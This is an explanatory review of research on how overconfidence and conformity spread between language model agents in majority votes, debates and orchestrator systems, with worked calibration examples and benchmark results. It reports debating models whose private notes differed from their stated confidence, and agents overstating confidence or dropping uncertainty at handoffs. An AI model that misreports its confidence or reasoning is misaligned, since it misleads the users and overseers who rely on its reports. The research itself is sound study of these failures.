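# How overconfidence spreads between language model agents

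## Agents, stated confidence and calibration

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to each possible next token and picking one. A language model agent is a running instance of such a model with its own prompt, context and task, and other instances may read its output. Developers combine agents because another attempt can catch a mistake, or because a task is too large for one instance. But mistakes can also spread between agents. For example, one agent may give a wrong answer and say it is almost certain. If the others revise their answers to match, or a coordinating agent copies the claim into its report, the system presents the error with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

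Most experiments on this problem use small or outdated models, so a figure means little without the model's name and the test date.

### Three ways of combining agents

In a majority vote, several agents answer the same question without seeing each other's work, and a script picks the most common answer. The agents can be copies of one model, since a model that samples its tokens at random can give different answers to the same question.

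Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and the final answer comes from the last round.

In one illustration, two agents add up the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent gets the right total, 595. The other guesses the number of rubies and gets 225. After reading both solutions, it changes its answer to 560, and a round later it says that it agrees with its peer on 595.

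Three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds scored 81.8% on arithmetic problems, against 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school mathematics, debate's lead over the majority vote was smaller (85.0% against 81.0%) and within the margins of error. Du and colleagues described the agents as rather "agreeable" and reported that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

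Later work found less benefit from debate. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A single agent got 75.13% right and used 700 tokens per question. A majority vote of the five got 76.22% and used 3,500 tokens. When the agents disagreed and each had to reconsider alone, the vote rose to 77.35% and used 4,469 tokens. When they read each other's full reasoning instead, the vote was no more accurate, at 77.35%, and used 7,019 tokens. The experiment tested one round among copies of one model, so the result may not hold for longer debates or debates between different models.

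An orchestrator divides a task among workers instead of having them all repeat it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the version behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent analyses the query, saves a plan and starts several subagents, each with its own objective and context. The subagents search in parallel and condense their findings for the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether to start more subagents. A separate agent then adds the citations. Anthropic reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test, and that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

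A handoff is any point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. An orchestrator system has many handoffs, and each involves some compression. Orchestrator systems are also the most common arrangement, and *Agensh* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Copilot and Kimi among the tools that have adopted it. Research has focused less on these systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most evaluations of multi-agent systems for using static question sets, with no environment for the agents to act in.

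### Harmful and beneficial flips

When an agent changes its answer after reading other agents' answers, the change is called a harmful flip if it goes from right to wrong and a beneficial flip if it goes from wrong to right, as in the treasure chest example. An agent can also swap one wrong answer for another, which changes the vote count but not the agent's own accuracy.

Models often change their answers even without seeing what other agents chose, so a raw count of changes during a debate greatly overstates the agents' influence on each other. Hao and colleagues took the questions on which their five agents disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without showing it any peer's answer. The answer changed in 37% of the 5,200 agent-question pairs. Among the pairs whose answer did not change in this control, 960 switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw what its peers had chosen.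 Of these switches, 349 were beneficial, 295 were harmful and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. In 49.2% of the unchanged pairs where the agent started out wrong, no peer had the right answer, so the agent could not make a beneficial switch by adopting a peer's answer.

Other experiments had worse results. In the debates of *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a debating panel with a single reference model at judging whether a text is supported by its source. When they disagreed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. Some of that variation probably comes from the choice of reference model, since several results reversed when the experimenters used a different one.

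### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to learn how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it. Its stated confidence is the number it gives ("90%") or the wording it chooses ("certainly", "possibly"). This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe systematic overconfidence as a common limitation of this method, with models favouring high, round numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

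A confidence figure can also come from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, usually as their geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. This needs no extra generation, but it needs access to the probabilities, which commercial interfaces may not provide, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025).

Token probabilities for an answer also depend on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the token probabilities of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it. The average score for the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Scores were mostly too low after the bare question, but too high after the original prompt for every model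 on every dataset. The contexts they tested contained no messages from other agents, but a debate changes the preceding text in every round, so token scores probably shift there too.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and measure the agreement. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the cost by the number of samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used four samples per question by default and 32 on a set of competition mathematics problems. For an agent that takes many steps, each sample is a full run of the task.

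Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested all three methods on agents that use tools over many turns, with five models ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. Agreement among repeated runs was often the best predictor of success. Among the methods that need little compute, self-assessment was the best in most settings, but no method was reliable for every model and task.

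A majority vote among copies of one model works the same way as the agreement method, so the share of the vote can serve as a confidence figure, but only if the copies haven't read each other's output. Stated confidence is the only kind that passes between agents automatically, because it is part of the text they read. An agent receives token probabilities or agreement rates only if a developer has written them into the message.

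### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

A source of confidence is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

P(right | confidence = p) = p.

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. A common measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin are averaged, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

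The Brier score needs no bins. For n answers with confidence cᵢ and outcome yᵢ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), it is the mean squared gap:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead measures how likely a randomly chosen right answer is to have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties broken by a coin toss. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

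If an agent is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.70, each right answer contributes (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 to its Brier score and each wrong one contributes (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same agent always states 0.95, the score is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because a constant confidence can't rank right answers above wrong ones. The table adds two more agents with the same 70% accuracy.

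| What the agent states | Calibrated | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.70 | yes | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| always 0.95 | no | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.98 when wrong | no | 0.288 | 1 |
| 0.90 on the half of the questions where it is right 90% of the time, 0.50 on the half where it is right 50% of the time | yes | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones are different things, and an agent can have either without the other. The agent that always states 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The agent that moves between 0.98 and 0.99 looks very overconfident, but a reader who knew which value it gave its wrong answers could pick out every error. The Brier score combines both qualities. Lin and colleagues explain that it splits into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit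 for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the agent that always states 0.95, these are 0.0625, 0 and 0.21.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested agents on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The confidence they read from the tokens of the agent's last step had an ECE of 0.424 and a Brier score of 0.413. Temperature scaling, a rescaling fitted afterwards on labelled examples, reduced these to 0.139 and 0.258. The confidence was then much better calibrated on average, but it was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, as the AUROC went from 0.614 to 0.610.

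The second ability is arguably more urgent for a system of agents, since a peer or an orchestrator has to decide which particular message to believe. Kim and Kang also found that when they gave their models an answer from outside and asked how likely it was to be correct, the stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. An agent that reads a peer's answer is in much the same position.

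### What it means for overconfidence to spread

Overconfidence has spread when a receiving agent, or the whole system, is more confident in a claim than the evidence supports. An error can spread without overconfidence spreading too. If one agent writes "possibly 1859, about 40%" and the next reports "1859, about 40%", the second agent has repeated the wrong date but kept the 40% estimate, which gives readers a reason to check it.

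A rise in confidence after reading a peer's output is not a fault in itself, because the peer may have found something new. Overconfidence can also spread through a true claim, as when an agent passes one on at 99% confidence and the evidence supports only 60%, though this does no damage on that question. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that errors in an agent's working record were amplified 17.2 times in systems of independent agents and 4.4 times under a central coordinator. These factors measure how much errors were amplified, not how confident the agents were in them.

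When agents agree, the confidence their agreement justifies depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose each of three agents picks the right one of two equally likely answers 70% of the time, and all three pick the same one. If they worked independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which justifies 93% confidence. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 0.7/0.3, which justifies 70%. A system that reports 93% in the second case is overconfident even though no single agent overstated its confidence.

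Multi-agent systems often have no agreed confidence figure to check. Earlier work on debate used confidence to trigger a debate or settle a disagreement but, as *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) observes, never defined a final confidence for the system as a whole. Researchers therefore have to infer a system's confidence from the share of the vote, the confidence stated in the last round, or whether the system acts on a claim without checking it.

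An example with three agents shows how overconfidence can cause harm. The agents are asked when the Suez Canal opened, which was in 1869. Agent A confuses the opening with the start of construction and answers 1859 with 95% confidence. Agents B and C, answering independently, would each say 1869 with 45% confidence.

In a majority vote, 1869 wins two to one, because the script reads only the answers and does not use A's stated confidence of 95%. If a developer weights the votes by stated confidence, A's answer of 1859 scores 0.95 and 1869 scores 0.90, so the wrong date wins. The weighting causes this error without making B or C any more confident.

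In a debate, B and C find A's message in their context. B, which wasn't sure, switches to 1859, a harmful flip. In the next round, C sees that both peers answered 1859 and switches too. A user who sees only the unanimous last round would take it for three separate opinions, though all three answers come from A's confusion. Here the harm happens between rounds, when the agents read each other's answers.

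When B is the orchestrator, it sends A to find the canal's opening date and C to find its length. Neither B nor C looks into the date, so no agent has the correct year, 1869, to set against A's claim. B writes "the canal opened in 1859" in its report and dates the canal's effects on shipping from that year. The harm enters at the handoff, and it could do so even if A had not overstated its confidence. If A had reported 1859 at 40%, B could have dropped the number while condensing and written the same flat sentence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) is named for this problem, in which a doubtful intermediate result becomes a clean output that the next agent over-trusts.

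## How agents' stated confidence changes when they argue

An agent should usually become less sure when a peer that is equally good at the task disagrees. Suppose two agents, working independently, each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If they give the same answer, each should be 84% confident, by the calculation used earlier for three agents. If they give opposite answers, the evidence cancels out, and each should drop to 50% until it has read the other's reasons.

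The two agents agree on 58% of questions, where their justified confidence is 0.845, and disagree on 42%, where it is 0.5. Their average justified confidence after comparing answers is therefore 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as before they compared answers. Reading each other's reasons can raise this average, because an agent may spot a mistake and fix it. But if the agents were calibrated before the argument, their average confidence should rise only as much as their accuracy does.

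### Why two debaters can't both expect to win

A zero-sum debate can show overconfidence even on questions without known answers, such as policy questions, where confidence can't be compared with accuracy. Two agents argue opposite sides and each states its chance of winning. Exactly one can win, so the two figures should add up to 100%. If both debaters say 75% in each of 100 debates, their predictions imply 150 wins. Only 100 are possible, so the debaters must be overconfident as a group.

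A single debate is weaker evidence of overconfidence, since two debaters with different information can reasonably estimate chances of winning that don't add up to 100%. Over many debates, different information can't justify an average estimate above 50%, because half of all debaters lose. A debate between two copies of the same model is a stricter test because neither copy is the stronger debater. Each should start at 50% unless one side of the question is easier to argue.

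In debates where models rated their own chances of winning, they became more overconfident after reading counter-arguments. Their private notes sometimes differed from the ratings they gave.

The chance of winning a debate is different from the chance of being right. A debater defending a false claim may correctly expect to win because it argues well. A model assigned one side may also treat high confidence as part of the role. Neither problem arises when agents debate factual questions and are free to change their answers.

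### Confidence on questions with a right answer

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) had two models debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, were from early 2025 and trained to reason at length before answering. One model, picked at random, answered first and stated its confidence, and the second looked for flaws in the answer. If the second model agreed, the debate ended. If it disagreed, the first model could defend its answer or switch. If the first model defended its answer, the second replied once more.

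In one debate, Qwen3 and DeepSeek considered a product whose demand affects both its supply and its price but hasn't been measured. They had to say whether the overall correlation between supply and price is a more correct guide to the effect of supply than a separate comparison at each level of demand. Qwen3 answered no with 100% confidence. DeepSeek answered yes with 90% confidence, arguing that nobody can adjust for something they haven't measured. Qwen3 replied that the question was about which method is correct in principle, and stayed at 100%. DeepSeek then switched to no, again with 90% confidence.

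Neither model's stated confidence fell below 60% in the experiment, and both seldom gave a figure between 65% and 80%. They were somewhat less confident on harder questions, but generally as confident in their wrong answers as in the right ones.

A minimum stated confidence of 60% makes some sense, because an agent that gives its yes-or-no answer less than a 50% chance should switch to the other one. But when two agents give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy is 50%. If both state at least 60% confidence, they are overconfident by at least 10 percentage points on average. The same reasoning applies to zero-sum debates.

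Agents did not become less confident when they defended their answers against criticism, and they usually became considerably more confident when an opponent persuaded them. A peer that agreed immediately was very confident in the answer, even if the opening agent had not been.

Some of this increase in confidence was justified. Accuracy rose from 84.16% to 89.41% for Qwen3 and from 78.03% to 87.45% for DeepSeek, and when the models disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong. An agent that switched therefore had some reason to trust its new answer more than its old one. The increase is harder to justify for agents that kept their answers. Some may have found a real flaw in the criticism, but in 148 debates the two models still disagreed at the end, so at least one of them was wrong.

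During debate, the opening agent's peer also corrected 577 wrong answers that the agent had given with more than 90% confidence. Vamosi doesn't count the confident errors that survived, but there were at most about 1,270, because at most 12.6% of the final answers were wrong. Debate therefore corrected at least 31% of the opening agent's confident errors (577 of about 1,850). The real share must be higher, because some of the final errors were right answers that debate changed to wrong ones.

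An error could also survive because neither model disputed it. The two models agreed immediately on 93% of the easiest questions and on about three quarters of the hardest. If both had made the same mistake, the debate ended without correcting it. Some other systems start a debate only when the opening agent states low confidence, which would leave even more errors uncorrected. Vamosi estimates that relying on the opening agent's confidence, without asking its peer, would have reduced accuracy by 5.7%.

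### Token probabilities during a debate

Stated confidence may not match the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) recorded the token probabilities of two GPT-4o-mini agents as they argued about student essays, which neither agent could score. One agent, the Constructor, argued that an essay met a marking criterion. The other, the Auditor, read that argument and pointed out the essay's weaknesses.

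Both agents' token probabilities started high, dropped sharply within the first 50 tokens, levelled off through the middle of the response, and swung widely after about 550 tokens. The high start may simply reflect the prompt, which told the agents to organize their answers under fixed headings. In the level stretch, the Constructor's probabilities were about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's.

Keramati and colleagues suggest that the Auditor's figure is lower because a critic has more possible things to write about, which makes each word less predictable. The lower figure doesn't show that the Auditor doubted its criticism. Each agent spoke only once, so the experiment tracks how probabilities change within a message, not whether an agent becomes more or less sure after reading a rebuttal.

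A second model, GPT-5-mini, then scored the reasoning in each message on how well the agent followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence. It also flagged critical failures such as invented evidence. The table shows how well token probabilities predicted these scores and flags. The first four rows are rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The last row is an AUROC.

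| What the judge scored | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justifying claims | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Citing evidence | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Total score | 0.350 | 0.202 |
| Critical failure (AUROC) | 0.804 | 0.634 |

Token probabilities only weakly predicted the quality of the Constructor's reasoning, and they predicted the quality of the Auditor's even less well. They were better at detecting the Constructor's critical failures. A developer who used them to decide which messages to trust would get the least reliable results for the Auditor, whose job is to find mistakes.

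Even these figures are probably too favourable, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities, such as averaging only the first or last part of a message, and reported the strongest result for each score. A single judge rated the reasoning, not whether the agent's position was correct. The experiments covered only essay scoring, leaving mathematics and factual questions for later work.

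### Stronger debaters and the judges who read them

A debate between confident agents can also mislead a third model judging it. Elasky and Nakasako tested this on coding tasks with GPT-5, a stronger model than those in the experiments above. The judge endorsed 30% of the wrong solutions without a transcript. It endorsed 39% after a consultancy, where participants argue for their solutions without debating each other, and 90% after a debate.

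Debate lowered the judge's accuracy mainly when both participants had the wrong solution. In those cases, the judge was correct 62% of the time after a consultancy and 11% of the time after a debate. A likely reason is that each debater defends its own solution and has no incentive to say that both are wrong. The experiment measured the judge's errors, not the debaters' stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 becomes more confident during an argument.

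Debate can also make a judge less likely to accept wrong answers. This accounted for most of the benefit in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers code and logic problems. In that design, a critic challenges another model's answer without having to defend a rival solution. Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference to the judges' scores. The benefit depended partly on whether judges checked the answer themselves in response to the criticism or simply believed the critic.

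### Why confidence might rise

The prompts may partly explain Vamosi's results. Vamosi told both models to "be confident in your thinking" and that there were no trick questions, because in early trials they had doubted their answers and taken much longer. Vamosi didn't repeat the experiment without this instruction, since the full run had already taken 380 hours. The instruction could explain why confidence was high from the start, but it explains the rise less well, because it was in both the opening prompt and the debate prompt.

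Training may also favour assured answers. Developers often tune models on human ratings, and raters may prefer an answer that sounds certain. When training rewards only correct answers, a model gains nothing by stating its doubts accurately if a right answer earns the same reward at 60% confidence as at 99%. Small instruction-tuned models state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Neither Vamosi nor Keramati and colleagues ran the same debates with a model before and after this tuning, which would test the explanation directly.

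Another possible cause is that agents treat agreement as new evidence. In Vamosi's debates, the peer read the opening agent's answer before giving its own, so its agreement was weaker evidence than an independent agent's. The peer's high confidence when it agreed fits this explanation, but it might have been just as confident without reading that answer. Testing this would require asking the peer the same question with and without the opening agent's message.

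An agent that switches to its opponent's answer may also copy the opponent's confidence. Both of Vamosi's models changed their answers more readily when the opponent was more confident. Vamosi couldn't tell whether the confident arguments were better or the models were responding to the stated confidence itself.

Finally, an agent's own earlier arguments may make it more confident. In a debate of several rounds, these arguments often stay in its context, and a model tends to continue a text consistently. The closest test of this is Kim and Kang's finding that an answer's token probabilities depend on the preceding text. But they varied the prompt rather than the agent's earlier messages, and the finding concerns token probabilities rather than stated confidence. A more direct test would label an agent's earlier argument as another agent's and check whether the first agent's confidence falls.

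## Conformity: changing an answer because others hold another

An agent conforms when it adopts an answer because others hold it, rather than because of the reasons they give. In the Suez example, C switches to 1859 after seeing that both of its peers gave that year. C conformed if it switched because of the agreement itself. But the debate record would look the same if A's explanation had convinced C, if C had sensibly treated two matching answers as evidence, or if C would have changed its answer anyway when asked again.

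### Separating conformity from other changes

Hao and colleagues had each agent reconsider alone, as a control for answers that would have changed anyway. To separate conformity from persuasion, an experimenter can first show the agent its peers' answers without their reasoning, then show the reasoning in a separate run.

Hao and colleagues also tested this with two further calls, both starting from the agent's first answer. They counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the bare answers. The table sorts all 5,200 agent-question pairs this way.

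| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing bare answers (conformity) | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held in both of those calls, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

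Of the 2,436 answers that changed after agents saw their peers' answers, 55% also changed when the agent reconsidered alone. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, 29.3% conformed.

The control asks an agent to reconsider alone only once, so it can miss an agent that would have changed its answer on another try. Some of the 960 cases are probably due to chance. The result also depends on the wording of the request. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when told to reconsider, but 8.8% when asked to answer again. The result varies even more between models. On the main question set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, so a raw count of flips in a Qwen3-Plus debate would be a poor measure of its peers' influence.

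Conformity is also hard to distinguish from persuasion. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o one peer with a wrong answer, using questions on which they expected it to give way. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4% of the time, and adding a claim that the answer was correct barely changed the rate (64.8%). Adding general text that did nothing to solve the problem raised the rate to 78.2%, and a plausible but wrong argument raised it to 87.0%. The general text contained no argument that could have persuaded GPT-4o, but someone reading a debate log would see an agent change its answer after reading its peer's explanation. The same text lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 23.8% to 11.8% and hardly affected Qwen3-Plus. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with the plausible argument than with the general text.

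### When following the majority is right

Neither control separates conformity from rational updating, because a peer's bare answer is evidence too. How much it should count depends on how reliable the peers are. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question with calibrated confidence c, and each peer is independently right with probability p. If the peers who disagree with the agent outnumber those who agree by k, the agent should switch when

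(p / (1 − p))ᵏ > c / (1 − c).

If independent peers are each right 70% of the time, the agent should give way to one dissenting peer when its own confidence is below 70%, to two when it is below 84%, to three when it is below 93%, and to seven when it is below 99.7%. With more than two possible answers, agreement between peers is usually stronger evidence, because independent agents that are wrong are less likely to give the same wrong answer.

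An overconfident agent will get this calculation wrong. If it is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time, it will keep its answer when three peers disagree, though two should have been enough to change it.

Copied answers count only once here too, so if six of the seven peers copied the seventh, the threshold drops from 99.7% to 70%. If the peers are instances of one model, the threshold is somewhere in between, even if they never read each other's answers, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

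Following the majority is a good policy when the peers are better than chance, answered separately, and the agent has no strong evidence of its own. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four constructed peers, it ended with the right answer 5.6% of the time if none of them had it, 14.0% if one did, 61.2% if two did and 89.2% if three did. Real groups often had no correct majority. Among agents that started out wrong and kept their answer when alone, only 11.3% faced a majority of peers with the right answer.

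Discouraging conformity in general doesn't solve this. Hao and colleagues prompted agents to think independently, targeting the 20% most likely to switch answers. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, but beneficial switches fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably change.

### Asch's experiment and BenchForm

The standard test of conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. Seven to nine actors answered aloud before the real participant, and on some trials they all named the same wrong line. Participants gave the same wrong answer on about 32% of those trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%. Most people can match the lines easily, so Asch could attribute the errors to social pressure.

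In the language model version, the experimenter usually writes the peers' answers into the prompt. The experimenter makes these answers wrong, so every switch to them is an error, but the model has no way to know that. By the formula above, a model that is 95% sure of its answer should switch if seven independent peers, each 70% accurate, all give the same different answer. These tests therefore measure how much peers' answers can influence a model, and a high rate of switching doesn't by itself prove that the model reasoned badly.

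*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early conformity benchmark built from 3,299 reasoning questions. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 series, each with six scripted peers. When the peers gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o got wrong 24.4% of the questions it had solved alone, compared with 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B and 95.3% for Qwen2-7B. These figures count any wrong answer, including ones no peer had given, and the study had no control for models changing their answers when asked again.

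In other set-ups, the peers had also answered earlier questions. When they had answered those correctly before giving a wrong answer, GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9%, and the rates of three of the other four largest models also rose. Trusting peers with a good record is sensible, although nobody told the models which earlier answers were right.

BenchForm's best-known result on majority size comes from the reverse set-up, called Doubt, in which the peers answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. Of the questions Llama3-70B had solved alone, it got 69.9% wrong when all six peers agreed and 32.6% wrong when only three did. These figures measure distrust, because the majority was right and the model rejected its answer, though Weng and colleagues interpret them as more conformity to larger majorities. The peers' record in the earlier rounds also differed when the majority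 was smaller, which may have made the model less suspicious.

### Seven wrong peers

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) stayed closer to Asch's design. They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that included a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone. When a model was right, they showed it seven peers giving the same wrong letter without explanation. The models adopted that letter 13.3% of the time on average.

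Much of the difference between models came from how well they could do the task. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the others. On the line test, five of the 12 models conformed more often than Asch's 32%, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. On the other eight tasks, nine of the 96 combinations of model and task exceeded 32%, and four of those were on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Larger models solved more questions alone, but size did not significantly predict the average conformity rate. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 40.8%, and no other model averaged more than 16.9%.

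Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved the average rate to 6.7%.

Soffer and colleagues also replaced some of the wrong peers with ones that gave the right answer. The table shows how often models that answered without reasoning still adopted the wrong letter.

| Model size (parameters) | 0 of 7 peers right | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right | 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
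| Up to 4 billion | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The small and medium models mostly kept following the wrong answer until about as many peers gave the right one, as they would if they were counting votes. A single peer with the right answer did not help them as it had helped Asch's participants. The largest models improved with each additional peer that gave the right answer.

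Labels changed how often models followed wrong peers, even when the labels carried no information about accuracy. When the prompt told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it followed wrong peers from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and wrong peers from Group Green 4.2% of the time. Models followed wrong peers labelled as AI assistants 17.4% of the time and those labelled as humans 11.8% of the time. The rate for peers labelled as humans was not significantly different from the rate for unlabelled peers. When a single human gave the right answer against a wrong AI majority, models followed the majority more often, 20.0% of the time.

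A safety credential had an even stronger effect. Models followed wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the prompt described the peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited, and 6.2% when it said they were not. The rate was highest, 35.8%, when a wrong majority had the credential and a single correct peer did not. Most of the effects of group labels disappeared when models used reasoning, but Soffer and colleagues tested the credentials only without reasoning.

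### Current frontier models

The models in these experiments are much weaker than today's best. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model to fill the blank in ten sentences, such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest", 100 times each. The model then chose between four words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen a word it rarely picked itself. Each multiple-choice question was also asked 100 times per condition, so the comparison accounts for variation between tries.

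All six models moved towards the group's word, but only when it was plausible. With ten other participants, the group's word gained 49 percentage points on average if the model had often written that word itself, and 30 points if it was a close synonym the model had never written. A word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning gained nothing. For words the model had often written, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single other participant produced a gain of 22 points, and going from five to ten made little difference.

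These sentences can have several good answers, so a model that follows the group often gives an answer just as good as its own. The experiment doesn't show how often a frontier model would give up a correct answer to a factual question. But agents in a debate often make plausible mistakes, and these models moved most toward plausible alternatives. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, though they did not test this.

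### Majorities in live debates

Scripted peers don't respond to what an agent says, but the agents in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) debated each other live. The debates, mostly between three agents, were about logic puzzles in which every character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer after each discussion.

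Agents that began in a correct majority were still correct afterwards more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the teams. These agents already held the majority's answer, so keeping it isn't conformity as defined here. Wu and colleagues also had no control in which agents reconsidered alone, and some puzzles may have been too hard for the weaker models. Still, the few changes in which an agent broke with a wrong majority were the ones most strongly associated with group accuracy.

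The debates helped overall. The groups' majority answers were correct on 17.3% of the four-character puzzles before debating and 69.3% afterwards. On eight-character puzzles, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

Debate often made groups less accurate in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, which tested ten different groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. On commonsense questions, all ten groups lost accuracy, by up to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, seven lost accuracy, and a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On grade-school mathematics, six of the ten improved. The accuracy of the group with three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than one percentage point on every test.

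The agents in these debates read each other's reasoning, so both conformity and persuasion contribute to the losses. The results may differ between tasks because an agent can check a peer's arithmetic or logic step by step, but has less to check in an argument about common sense and may rely on what the others think.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu compared how often peers lead models to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026). Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read the bare answers of six scripted peers and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Right peers had less effect, with the models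 correcting 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were split and 51.5% when all six were right.

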